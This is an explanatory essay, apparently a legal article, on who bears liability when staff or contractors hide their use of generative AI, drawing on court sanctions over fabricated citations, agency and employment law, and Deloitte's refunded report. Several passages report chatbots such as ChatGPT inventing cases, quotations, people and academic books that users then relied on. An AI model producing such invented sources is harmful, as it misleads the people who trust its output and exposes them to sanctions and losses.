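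Imputed knowledge does not make an honest manager dishonest. In the English case *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), a seller's agent made a false statement about a bungalow, believing it to be true. The seller knew the facts but did not know that the agent had made the statement. The courts refused to combine the agent's statement with the seller's knowledge to establish fraud. Likewise, the firm in the example could have broken its contract without deceiving the client, provided neither the manager nor the analyst acted dishonestly towards the client.

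Statutes can also limit whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a company buying business insurance is treated as knowing mainly what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. An ordinary analyst's hidden use of AI would not automatically count, although the company must also disclose what a reasonable search would have revealed. No reported decision appears to have applied any of these rules to hidden AI use, so it is uncertain when a firm can plead ignorance.

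### The German defence of careful supervision

German tort law gives the employer a defence that English and American law do not. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer is liable when a person it has assigned to a task unlawfully harms a third party while doing it. The employer can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care in choosing the person and, where necessary, in supervising them and providing equipment. It can also do so by proving that the harm would have happened even with that care.

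A ban on AI could therefore help a German employer more than an English one. The German firm could use its policy, training records and checks on earlier reports to show that it had supervised the analyst properly. A ban that nobody enforced would be weaker evidence. The analyst's concealment might even help the firm if the firm could show that reasonable supervision would not have uncovered the AI use.

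The defence is less useful against the client. German tort law generally gives limited protection against purely financial loss, so the client would normally sue on its contract. Section 278 of the code makes a party responsible for the fault of the people it uses to perform a contract, even if it supervised them carefully. The firm would therefore be liable for the analyst's failure to check the sources, much as it would be in England. The difference between German and English law matters mainly to outsiders without a contract, such as someone injured because an engineer relied on a chatbot's calculation.

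### Suing the supplier

An outsider may also be able to sue the company that supplied the AI, but this is seldom an easy way to recover losses like those in the 40-claim example. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* concludes from the taskforce's statement that businesses that build or use applications are more likely to be liable for negligence than the developers of the underlying models, unless contracts provide otherwise. Pinsent Masons reports that the developer's risk rises the more a system does without human input. That risk is near its lowest for a chatbot that drafted a report for an analyst to review.

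The supplier usually warns users that the chatbot makes mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered such warnings when it rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false accusation by ChatGPT. The journalist who received the accusation had seen the warnings and soon found that it was false. The client in the example never saw any warning, because the analyst copied the text out of the chatbot and put his own name on it. That makes the client's reliance on the text more understandable, but it also gives the supplier a reason to blame the analyst.

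American product liability covers defects in design, manufacture and warnings, as Gabison and Xian explain, but courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles the question by covering software and AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. Under the new directive, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect where a case is technically very difficult to prove.

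The directive would still not help the client. Individuals can claim under it for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. A company that lost money because it believed an invented figure could not claim. A patient injured because a doctor relied on defective diagnostic software could claim against the manufacturer, even if the doctor never told the hospital about using the software.

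## When the supervisor is at fault for not checking

A firm that is not vicariously liable for an analyst's careless use of AI may still be directly liable for its own carelessness. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is liable for harm that an agent causes if the principal was negligent in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. In the 40-claim example, the firm could have been negligent by keeping an analyst who had invented figures before, giving him a chatbot without telling him that it makes up sources, or sending his reports to clients without checking them.

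Direct liability can cover cases that vicarious liability misses. Even if the analyst is a freelancer, the firm can be liable for its own carelessness in passing on his work. The client would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, that a reasonable firm would have checked more, and that the extra checking would have prevented the loss. The last point can be hard to prove. Suppose a reasonable manager would have checked five of the 40 sources at random. She would have had only about a 24% chance of finding at least one of the two invented publications, so her failure to check any probably made no difference. If reasonable care meant checking all 40, her failure to do so caused the loss.

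Much therefore depends on how much checking the law expects. Most of the evidence comes from decisions about lawyers who filed documents citing court cases that an AI system had invented. *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Kansas, mentions a database that had recorded 509 such incidents by November 2025. Lawyers have stricter duties than most managers, so these decisions do not settle what the manager in the example had to do. But many of them concern people who relied on work that someone else had produced with AI without telling them.

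### The duty that comes with a signature

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document filed in a US federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports its arguments or that there are serious grounds for changing that law. An invented case does not count as existing law, and courts generally apply an objective test, so a lawyer who honestly believed the case was real has still broken the rule if a reasonable lawyer would have looked it up.

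A signer can have other people do the research but remains responsible for it. The official note to the 1993 version of the rule, which the US District Court for the District of Utah quoted in *Moulder v. Davis School District* (2026), describes a "nondelegable responsibility to the court". The note adds that the signer is usually the person to sanction.

Courts of appeals disagree about whether sanctions require bad faith when a judge, rather than the opposing party, starts the process. The Kansas court noted that the Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires bad faith if the lawyer had no chance to withdraw the document, but the Kansas court did not require it. A signer who didn't know a colleague had used AI could therefore escape a Rule 11 sanction in one state and receive one in another.

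Lawyers who manage other people have further duties under the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adapted. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers assistants who are not lawyers, such as paralegals. Under both, managers must make reasonable efforts to have suitable measures in place across the firm, and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that the people under them follow professional standards.

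Under California's version of Rule 5.1, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out in *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a supervisor who did not order or approve a subordinate's conduct is responsible for the subordinate's violation only if the supervisor knew of the conduct while there was still time to limit the damage. A supervisor will often not meet that condition when the subordinate hid the AI use. However, a supervisor who made no reasonable effort to supervise is still at fault, because the rule treats that failure as a separate violation.

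The ABA applied these rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Managers must set clear policies on the permitted uses of generative AI, and supervisors must make sure that lawyers and other staff are trained in the tools they use. State bars have added their own guidance, including a February 2025 Texas opinion under which lawyers should always verify the output of generative AI tools.

English rules similarly hold solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, issued new AI guidance in May 2026, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability*. The Solicitors Regulation Authority is reviewing its own guidance, *Effective supervision*, after a Court of Appeal decision in March 2026.

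### Lawyers who relied on someone else's research

The Utah Court of Appeals' *Garner v. Kadince* (2025) concerns a chain similar to the one in the 40-claim example. An unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT to prepare a petition, and a lawyer at the firm signed and filed it without checking the cases it cited. The opposing lawyers found that one of those cases, *Royer v. Nelson*, did not exist outside ChatGPT's output. Neither of the firm's two lawyers on the case knew the clerk had used AI, and the firm had never discussed AI with its staff, even informally.

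The court ordered the signer to pay the other side's legal fees for dealing with the petition and to give $1,000 to a legal charity. Both lawyers had to refund their client's payment for the work. The signer's ignorance made some difference, because Utah's rule against false statements to a court applies to lawyers who make them knowingly or recklessly. The judges found that these lawyers had done neither but had failed in their separate duty to check.

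Undisclosed AI research can also pass from one firm to another. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance dispute, a lawyer at one firm used several AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to a second firm. The lawyers there did not know where the research had come from and did not ask. They put the research into a ten-page brief, and nobody at either firm checked it. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

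The brief went to a special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute over evidence. He found some of the citations persuasive, but when he tried to read them, he could not find two. After he asked about those two, the second firm removed them and sent back a brief that still had about six other errors. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100 jointly, most of it to cover his fees. He called the affair a collective failure and did not penalize any individual lawyer, since all of them had admitted their mistakes. But he considered the second version perhaps the worst part of the affair, because by then the lawyers had a specific reason to distrust the research.

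England's leading decision is Sharp (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey*, which deals with two cases together. In the first, a barrister acting for a homeless man cited cases that did not exist. New Law Journal reported that the judge at the earlier hearing could not determine whether AI was to blame. He still ordered both the barrister and her instructing solicitors to pay costs, and referred them to their regulators. According to Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court*, he held the whole legal team responsible for the document, including the solicitors.

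In the second case, the client did legal research that his lawyer would usually do. Hamad Al-Haroun, who was suing a bank, used AI to help with the research, and his solicitor put it before the court unchecked. Sharp held that the duty to check applies equally to lawyers who use AI for research and to those who rely on someone else who has. She compared it to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work or for material found on the internet. She also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had. The court did not start contempt proceedings against either lawyer, according to New Law Journal. EIN's *Upper Tribunal issues further stern warning for immigration practitioners on AI misuse* (2026) reports that another tribunal has since repeated the message, in a decision covering the duties to check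 authorities and to supervise staff.

### How judges divide the fault

The order in *Lexos* is useful because five lawyers signed the same documents after doing very different amounts of work. Lexos was suing Overstock over patents, and its briefs contained eleven sets of errors. These included a citation to a Kansas case that did not exist, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*. The case number cited belonged to a benefits appeal that the same judge had decided. One lawyer had used ChatGPT without telling the others. He had also asked it to take the role of a judge and write an order in his client's favour.

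The judge fined the lawyer who had used AI $5,000 and revoked his permission to appear in her court. She fined the lead lawyer and another senior lawyer $3,000 each for signing documents they had never read. She fined the local lawyer $1,000. He had read the documents but not checked the citations, and he had accepted his mistake and explained how his firm would prevent another. The most junior lawyer had made small edits to the AI user's draft. The judge found that he too had broken Rule 11, but she only admonished him because his superiors had neither asked nor expected him to question a colleague with 30 years' experience.

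The senior lawyers pointed out that their firm banned AI altogether, but this did not help them because the AI user worked for another firm and the ban had never applied to him. The judge also saw no sign of training, enforcement or checks behind the ban. She ordered the lead lawyer to introduce procedures to ensure citations were accurate. The AI user had promised never to use AI to find cases again, but she found this inadequate too because it did not address verification.

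A supervisor can also be at fault after being told that the work was checked. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a New York lawyer told a new law clerk to double-check every citation in a motion, and the clerk said this had been done. The clerk had secretly used AI research tools made for lawyers, and the motion contained at least eight bad citations. The lawyer argued that she had acted reasonably in trusting a recent graduate of a respected law school. Kearney, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, disagreed because the lawyer had signed the motion without looking up the cases herself.

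She made matters worse after the opposing side identified a false quotation. That same day, her staff caught the clerk using undisclosed AI in two other cases, but she did not recheck the motion, and a week later she filed another document in support of it. When the judge demanded an explanation, she ran the clerk's answers through AI detectors but apparently still did not read the cases. She also dismissed the clerk, which Kearney called a "misallocation of responsibility". He ordered her to pay $4,000 of her own money to a legal charity. Her local colleague, who had signed without checking but quickly accepted responsibility, only had to send the decision to a lawyers' association.

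A supervisor can be sanctioned over a brief he did not sign. In *Hill v. Workday*, a former employee's lawsuit, a lawyer at a small firm used an AI research tool that the firm had adopted and cited a case that did not exist. The managing partner had not written, read or signed the brief, though his name was on it. He said he had trained the lawyer and worked with her for seven years, and that a salesperson had told him there was "no way" the tool could invent cases. The court fined him $1,001 and ordered him to take courses on supervision and AI. Rule 11 did not cover this type of brief, so the court relied on its local rules, which incorporate California's duty to supervise.

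| Case | Who used AI | Who else knew | Sanctions on others | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garner*, Utah, 2025 | A law clerk | Neither lawyer | Signer paid fees and $1,000; both lawyers refunded the client | Signer did not check the cases |
| *Lacey*, California, 2025 | A lawyer at the first firm | Nobody at the second firm | Both firms jointly paid $31,100 | Neither firm checked, and the second resubmitted errors after a warning |
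| *Ayinde*, England, 2025 | Not established at the first hearing | Not established | Barrister and solicitors paid costs and faced referral to regulators | The whole team was responsible for the document |
| *Lifetime Well*, Pennsylvania, 2026 | A law clerk | Neither signer | Supervisor paid $4,000; local lawyer had to circulate the decision | Both signed without checking, and the supervisor ignored warnings |
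| *Lexos*, Kansas, 2026 | One of five signers | None of the other four | Two paid $3,000, one paid $1,000, and one received an admonishment | None of them checked the citations |
| *Hill*, California, 2026 | A lawyer at the firm | Unclear, but the firm had adopted the tool | Managing partner paid $1,001 and took courses | He did not supervise the work |

A court can fine those who failed to check a filing more than the person who used AI. In *N.Z. v. Fenix*, a California case decided in December 2025, an outside lawyer used ChatGPT to draft and edit parts of several briefs, which the firm Hagens Berman filed. The ABA Journal's *Plaintiffs firm fined for filing 'hallucinated' material in OnlyFans case* reports that the judge fined the outside lawyer $3,000. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025) puts the total at $13,000, so the firm and its partner accounted for the other $10,000. The firm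 normally checked other firms' contributions but skipped the check because it knew this lawyer well, according to Kearney. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, earlier the same year, the judge instead fined the drafter $3,000 and two other signers $1,000 each.

These amounts are small for a law firm, and they vary too much to form a scale. A public finding of fault probably hurts more. Some judges have gone further than fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), which the Northern District of California discusses, a partner at a large firm had put his name on motions with false citations and admitted he had done little to check his team's work. The firm already had training and AI policies. The judge thought a fine would be too weak, so she reprimanded the lawyers, removed them from the case and made them show the order to their other clients.

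### Two judges whose staff used AI

In 2025 two American federal judges issued orders that relied on unchecked AI output from junior staff. The orders misquoted state law, mentioned people not involved in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, wrote to both judges, and each explained what had happened in a letter to the office that administers the federal courts.

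Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a securities case without telling him. He banned generative AI for research and drafting, but had told his staff so only in person. The intern had also broken a strict law school policy. The opinion went onto the public record on 30 June, and a defence lawyer pointed out its errors in a letter on 22 July.

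In Mississippi, Wingate (2025) issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that stops someone from doing something while a case continues. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the case file. The order appeared on 20 July, and the court replaced it three days later after the defendants asked for corrections. Wingate's letter does not mention a ban on AI or call the clerk's use of it unauthorised.

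Both judges wrote that drafts in their offices normally went through several levels of review, and that the flawed orders were early drafts that should never have reached the public record. This explains how the errors became public, but it doesn't show whether the usual review would have found them.

Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened the existing review. A written ban is harder to forget or misunderstand, but the intern had already ignored two bans. Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft, and staff print the cited cases and attach them to the final version. This can catch an invented case even if the first clerk never admits to using AI. Printed cases would not reveal an invented person or a false quotation from a defendant, so the second clerk also has to compare the draft with the case file. Both judges blamed the publication of the wrong draft,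 but neither letter describes a new control on who can publish an order.

The parties could not have sued either judge for damages, because American judges are immune from such claims over their judicial decisions. A party can instead ask for a correction, appeal or file a misconduct complaint, and Congress can ask questions, as Grassley did. A full explanation from the judge is especially important because there may be no trial to bring out the facts. Neals and Wingate gave theirs in October, about three months after the errors came to light.

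The courts' administrative office had already issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the guidance suggests that people who use AI consider whether to disclose that use. This would not have helped either judge much, because the intern or the clerk would still have made that decision.

### When ignorance excuses

A supervisor who did not know about AI use can still be at fault for not knowing. The manager in the 40-claim example is not at fault if she had no reason to suspect a chatbot and checked the report as carefully as a reasonable manager would, even if she missed the two invented publications. But if she sent the report out unread, or never asked the analyst how he had found 40 sources in an afternoon, she did not know because she was careless.

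Her fault is greater if she suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. For example, the client might have asked her whether the firm used AI, and she might therefore have told the analyst that she didn't want to hear how he worked so fast. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and the law often treats it as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court defined it as believing there is a high probability that a fact exists and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Under that definition, merely failing to ask is not wilful blindness, however foolish.

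None of the decisions described here found a supervisor wilfully blind to AI use. The second firm in *Lacey* probably came closest. The special master found that the two firms had together acted recklessly and that their conduct amounted to bad faith, partly because the second firm submitted more false citations after he had questioned two. The New York lawyer in *Lifetime Well* knew that her clerk had secretly used AI elsewhere, but she said she had not made the connection, and Kearney treated her failure as a lack of diligence and supervision. British MPs similarly criticised the chief constable of West Midlands Police for a lack of curiosity but did not accuse him of lying.

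The difference affects the penalty more than the duty to check. A lawyer in England can be in contempt of court for presenting false material only if they knew it was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Sharp explains that negligence is not enough. But many courts accept negligence for a breach of Rule 11. Kearney quotes an appeals court as saying that judges may sanction lawyers for "what they should have known, not just what they knew".

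Rules that depend on what a supervisor knew can discourage supervisors from asking questions. A manager who asks about AI and gets an honest answer has to act on it, while one who never asks can later say that she did not know. The duty to make reasonable efforts to supervise removes some of this advantage, since failing to ask can itself be a breach. Wilful blindness covers some of the remaining cases, but it is hard to prove because few people record a decision not to ask.

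A subordinate's deception does not fully excuse the supervisor either. Legal Futures' *Law firm owner rebuked for caseworker supervision failure* reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority rebuked the owner of an English firm over a badly prepared court application, although the caseworker had bypassed the firm's supervision procedure. The owner accepted that he had not supervised the matter properly. The report does not mention AI. In an Arizona case in 2025, a lawyer blamed a contractor who had drafted her brief and the junior colleague who was supposed to supervise the contractor. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another week, another AI hallucination sanction with a twist*, the court quickly rejected this argument because she was responsible for the whole case and had signed the brief.

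In all these cases the supervisor could have found the error by looking up a few citations, so the courts have not had to decide whether a supervisor is at fault when a careful check would have missed the error. The wording of Rule 11 suggests that a signer who made a reasonable inquiry would not be sanctioned.

Honesty after the discovery also matters. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a review of Oregon decisions, cites *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* as evidence that a firm may avoid sanctions if it is open with the court. Supervisors therefore have a reason to find out quickly what their staff did, since they cannot otherwise give a full account.

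### Whether a duty to check defeats the purpose of delegating

One objection is that people delegate to save time. If the manager has to repeat the analyst's work, she might as well write the report herself. The objection is even stronger when a signer has four colleagues on the same document, as in *Lexos*, since it would be wasteful for all five lawyers to look up every case.

Checking usually takes much less time than doing the work. If it takes five minutes to find a cited case and read the relevant page, checking the 27 citations in *Lacey* would have taken two and a quarter hours, while the special master's fees for dealing with the errors came to about $26,100. A lawyer who checks delegated work still saves the time it takes to find suitable cases and write the argument.

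Five minutes may be too little when a source is real but does not support the claim. The Kansas court found several examples in *Lexos*. In one, the brief cited a real patent decision to show that courts admit expert evidence even when the expert has misread the patent, but the appeals court in that decision had approved excluding evidence for that reason. Confirming that the case existed would not have revealed the problem. To catch it, a checker has to understand both the source and the argument, which means repeating some of the original work.

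Checking also takes longer the more subordinates a manager has. A managing partner with 20 lawyers, each filing one such brief a week, would need 45 hours a week to check them all, which no manager can do. But the partner can make sure that someone other than the drafter opens every source, and look at a few of the briefs to see whether this is happening. The Kansas court criticised the lawyers for collectively failing to set up any such system.

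Courts are less flexible about the people who sign. A California appeals court held in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) that the lawyer responsible for a filing must have personally read and verified every citation in it. In *Hill*, the Northern District of California accepted that delegation may often be appropriate but was still concerned that the managing partner had described no new procedure for checking citations himself. The Kansas court said that lawyers who had not reviewed a document "did not have to sign" it.

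Outside court, the amount of checking can vary with what is at stake. A manager can reasonably skim notes for an internal meeting if a mistake would waste ten minutes. She should have someone open every source in a report that a client will use to decide on a large investment, and a hospital should be stricter still about a table of drug doses. The amount of checking needed also depends on whether anyone further up the chain will check the work and whether they could still reverse a decision based on it. A busy manager may underestimate the stakes, especially if she doesn't know what the client plans to do with the report.

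This kind of duty applies to the finished work, so the manager can meet it without knowing how the analyst produced that work. Someone who tried to open all 40 sources would find that two do not exist, whether a chatbot or a dishonest analyst had invented them. Checking the output is therefore a good response to hidden AI use, as long as the principal mainly wants the work to be correct.

Checking works less well when the principal is paying for a person's own judgment, because every fact in an opinion can be correct even if the opinion came from a chatbot.

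## What the person in the middle owes, and who bears the loss

An analyst who presents a chatbot's opinion as his own may have broken a duty to his manager even if every fact in it is correct. The middle agent owes duties to the principal whether or not an outsider suffers a loss. If the firm has to pay for an outsider's loss, those duties also affect whether it can recover the money from the analyst.

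### The duties of an agent

The Restatement (Third) of Agency sets out these duties in American law and treats employees as agents. Under section 8.08, an agent must show the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. An agent who claims special skills must meet the standard of people who have them. An analyst who lets a chatbot draft a report and then checks every claim against its source has probably been careful enough, but one who reads the draft only for style has not. Because the standard follows ordinary practice, failing to use AI to look for mistakes may eventually become careless in some jobs.

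Under section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's text, an agent must also obey lawful instructions and stay within the authority the principal has given. That authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. If the firm bans chatbots, the analyst breaks this duty by using one, even if the report is good. If the firm has no rule, much depends on the job. The freelancer who interpreted an order for 500 spreadsheet tasks as permission to use AI had a fair argument, but a copywriter whose client paid extra for human writing would not.

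Section 8.10 requires an agent to act reasonably and to avoid conduct likely to damage the principal's business. The reading list of invented books probably hurt the newspapers more through lost reader trust than through lost money, and this duty covers that kind of harm.

The analyst may also breach Section 8.05 if he pastes a client's file into a private chatbot account. That section forbids an agent to use or communicate the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. The analyst could reply that he was finishing the firm's report and so serving the firm's purposes. That argument would be weaker if he had signed an agreement not to send the data to any outsider.

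### Work entrusted to one person

According to an old maxim, a delegate may not delegate, because a principal who chooses one person has not agreed to be served by another. Under Section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

A chatbot cannot be a subagent, because the section defines a subagent as a person. Taken literally, the rule does not require the analyst to get permission for a chatbot any more than for a calculator. He is still responsible for the result, and he has no subagent to share the blame. Kolt (2026) applies agency law to AI agents anyway and finds familiar problems of unequal information, discretion and loyalty. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on systems that make decisions very quickly and in ways people can't interpret.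 These measures can still work on the analyst, which is a good reason to hold him responsible.

Courts have traditionally let agents hand over mechanical tasks but not those that need the agent's own judgement. English contract law makes a similar distinction. In *British Waggon Co v Lea* (1880), a company that had hired out railway wagons and promised to repair them could have another company do the repairs, because the customer had no reason to care who did such routine work. But in *Edwards v Newland* (1950), a storage company broke its contract when it sent a customer's furniture to another firm's warehouse without asking.

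Tidying a bibliography can be delegated, as repairing wagons can, but a psychologist's assessment of a child cannot. Under section 3.04, an agent's performance of a non-delegable act does not count as the principal's. The psychologist is the chatbot's principal, so by the same reasoning, a psychologist who signs a chatbot's assessment has not assessed the child, even if the assessment is accurate, and the parents could reasonably refuse to pay.

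### When silence is a breach

Under Section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or if they matter to the agent's duties. The principal can waive this duty, and it does not apply if telling the principal would break a stronger duty to someone else.

It is often hard to guess whether a principal would want to know about AI use, since the clients in Hwang and colleagues' study disagreed about it. Most of the Microsoft employees who described good practice wanted the sender to verify the work, and few asked for disclosure. An analyst could reasonably conclude that his manager does not need to know that a chatbot wrote the first draft, but it would be unreasonable not to tell her that nobody opened the sources.

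| What happened | Is it a breach to keep quiet? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firm allows chatbots, and the analyst checked every source | Probably not | The manager got the careful report she asked for |
| The firm allows chatbots, and nobody checked the sources | Yes | She would want to know before sending the report out |
| The client hired the analyst for his own opinion, and a chatbot supplied it | Yes, even if the opinion is good | The client did not get what it paid for |
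| The manager said she did not want to know how he worked | Probably not, if he checked the sources | She gave up her right to that information |
| The analyst charged for eight hours and worked for one | Yes | The bill is false |

If AI is banned, an analyst who admits using a chatbot is confessing to misconduct, which English law may not require him to do. In *Bell v Lever Brothers* (1932), the House of Lords held that two senior managers did not have to reveal their own secret trading when they negotiated their departure. Company directors owe a stricter duty of loyalty, which can require them to disclose their own misconduct. An ordinary analyst can therefore sometimes keep quiet about breaking the ban, but he is not allowed to lie if his manager asks.

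If the work is good, the principal may have no loss to claim for. A manager who received a sound report from a salaried analyst has probably lost nothing a court could value in money, so her practical remedy is to discipline the analyst. But a client who paid £2,000 for a human-written report might recover £1,500 if an AI-assisted one of the same quality would have cost £500.

### Recovering the money from the employee

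Suppose the client loses £300,000 because of an invented figure, and the firm pays. Under English law, the firm can in principle recover the whole sum from the analyst. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked alongside him. The employer's insurer compensated the father and then sued the son in the employer's name. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the son had broken an implied promise in his employment contract to take reasonable care, and had to repay the money.

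Employers seldom use this right. An analyst who earns £40,000 a year cannot repay £300,000, and other staff would notice if the employer tried to recover it. The insurer usually bears the loss, so it has more reason to sue. But after *Lister*, British insurers agreed among themselves not to sue employees unless the employee had colluded with the victim or committed wilful misconduct.

Elsewhere, the law itself limits what an employer can recover from an employee. In New South Wales, the Employees Liability Act 1991 prevents an employer from passing its liability on to a merely careless employee. China's Civil Code lets an employer that has compensated an outsider recover from an employee only if the employee acted intentionally or with gross negligence. German labour courts generally spare an employee who was slightly careless, divide the loss for ordinary carelessness, and usually impose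 all or most of it for gross negligence.

The analyst could lose some of this protection by hiding the AI use. If he lied about checking the sources, his employer would have a good case for wilful misconduct. Breaking a ban on AI is weaker evidence, because he may have done so on purpose without expecting any harm. German courts ask whether the employee intended the damage as well as the breach, so knowingly breaking an AI policy would not be enough to make him liable for an intentional loss.

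The employer's own fault also counts against it. In *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), an inexperienced doctor gave a patient a fatal anaesthetic. The Court of Appeal made the hospital board bear 80% of the damages and the doctor 20%, because the board had left her without proper supervision. A firm that gave the analyst a chatbot, no training and a deadline that left no time to open 40 sources would face the same argument. Zhou Yuan, a law academic interviewed in *员工用AI辅助办公，出错谁担责？* (母, 2026), wants Chinese courts to separate the risks that come with the employer's tool from the fault of an employee who did not review its output.

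### Dismissal

Most disputes between employers and employees are likely to be about jobs, because an employer can dismiss an employee without having to collect money from them. 王 (2026), in *法治在线丨把数据表上传AI平台被辞退引发劳动争议 法院判了*, describes a Beijing case that the employer lost. An in-house legal employee of an insurance company, identified only as Ms Wu, handled compliance checks. In July 2024 she uploaded a table of problems found in the company's audits to an outside AI platform to help her analyse the data and make slides. A month later the company dismissed her, citing a serious breach of its information security rules, and withheld her bonuses.

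Ms Wu's managers had recommended the AI tool, so her use of it was not hidden. The company objected to where she had sent the data, and its case seemed credible at first. She had signed several confidentiality agreements and, according to 中国之声's *员工使用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院判了！* (2026), the company said she had attended information security training. It argued that legal staff had a higher duty of confidentiality than other employees and that the platform kept users' data to improve its models.

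An arbitration commission cancelled the dismissal, and both sides went to the Chaoyang District People's Court. The company's disciplinary rules applied only to deliberate leaks, and the court found that Ms Wu had been trying to do her job better, with a tool her managers had suggested. No company rule prohibited outside AI tools, and nobody had trained staff in using them. The company also failed to prove that the table was confidential or that uploading it had caused any loss, because the platform's general practice of keeping data was not enough evidence.

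The court ordered the company to continue her contract and pay her a little over 46,000 yuan. The company appealed and lost, 王 reports. Without a rule, the company could not show that she had knowingly done something it forbade. But its case had other weaknesses, and a written ban might not have been enough for a company whose managers recommended the tool anyway.

Lawyers elsewhere give employers similar advice. In Australia, Wolters Kluwer (2026) expects an employer to have a stronger misconduct case if it has told staff which AI systems they may use and trained them in the policy. It expects a worker to have a better defence if the policy is unclear or the employer's network let them open the AI system freely. In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), Canadian employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe treats AI as an ordinary work tool. She considers discipline appropriate when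 someone copies a claim the AI invented into client work without reviewing it, even if the employer had approved the tool. She distinguishes this from the case of an employee who followed the policy and checked the output but still missed a mistake.

Being open about using AI does not protect an employee whose work is bad. Information Age reports that Australia's Fair Work Commission upheld the dismissal of a software developer named Wibmer over messages he had drafted with AI. He called the AI a "collaborator" and accepted responsibility for what he had sent. The commission found the messages disproportionate and lacking in nuance, and thought AI had given him a false sense of security about them.

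Concealment makes the employer's case stronger. The staff member whom Gloucestershire Police dismissed had bypassed website blocks, and so could hardly claim an honest misunderstanding. The Illinois OEIG (2026), a state government watchdog, investigated an employee who was working for a private client on state time. He had put confidential details of a property project into an AI system, which he said he had used as a "form" to organise the information. The watchdog found that he had mishandled confidential information and broken rules on outside work. It would presumably have found the same if he had been open about using AI.

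No published court or tribunal decision appears to have upheld an employee's dismissal solely for not disclosing permitted AI use. Canadian arbitrators' decisions on other kinds of dishonesty suggest how such a case might go. In an award published by the Ontario Ministry of Labour (2026), the arbitrator noted that not every dishonest act deserves dismissal and that the penalty has to fit the circumstances. But the law firm Aird & Berlis explains that some dishonesty is serious enough to justify dismissal without earlier warnings.

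Lying about misconduct can do an employee more harm than the misconduct itself. Mathews Dinsdale's *A Cautionary Tale* describes a nurse who was first given a one-day suspension, which the arbitrator considered harsh. He still upheld her later dismissal because she had invented accounts of what happened and kept lying during the arbitration. An analyst who doesn't disclose that he used a permitted chatbot may deserve a warning at most. If he then invents a story about how he found the two missing publications, he gives the firm a much stronger reason to dismiss him.

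A supervisor can also dismiss a subordinate to shift blame. The judge in *Lifetime Well* thought the New York lawyer had done something like this when she dismissed her law clerk over citations that the lawyer herself had not read. In the IBM survey that Canadian HR Reporter cites, 43% of employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong.

### Deloitte's refund

A client can ask a contractor for its money back, though it cannot dismiss the contractor's staff. Deloitte's report for the Australian employment department is the best-documented example. A December 2024 contract required Deloitte to review the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients, including whether its code matched the law and the department's policies. It also required a statement of assurance and a final report, which Deloitte dated 4 July 2025.

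The employment department had agreed to some AI use. In a letter of 2 September 2025, later released by the Australian Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said it had proposed AI tools and described their risks. After an internal assessment, the employment department consented to a ChatGPT-based system for analysing code, hosted in the department's own Microsoft cloud account. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The letter does not mention consent to this second use or any contract clause on AI.

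Deloitte described both jobs as publishing tasks. For the citations, the team gave the AI a source list and draft citations and asked it to "complete" them in the required style. A language model completing a citation may supply a title or page number that nobody gave it, and then it is doing research, not just serving as a formatting tool. At least four references in the report appeared to cite academic works that did not exist, including two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford.

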